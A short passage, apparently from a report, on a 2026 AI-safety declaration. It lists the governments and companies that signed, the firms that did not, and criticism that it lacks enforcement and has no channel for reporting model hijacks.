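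The Dutch version of the declaration lists nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies. The companies include Hugging Face and Mistral AI, so a warning system could reach at least one major host and one developer of open-weight models. Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Google and Meta are not listed. *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (Anadolu Ajansı, 2026) reports that the declaration is open to new signatories. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. The declaration does not provide a contact to whom a researcher could report a working hijack of Qwen today.
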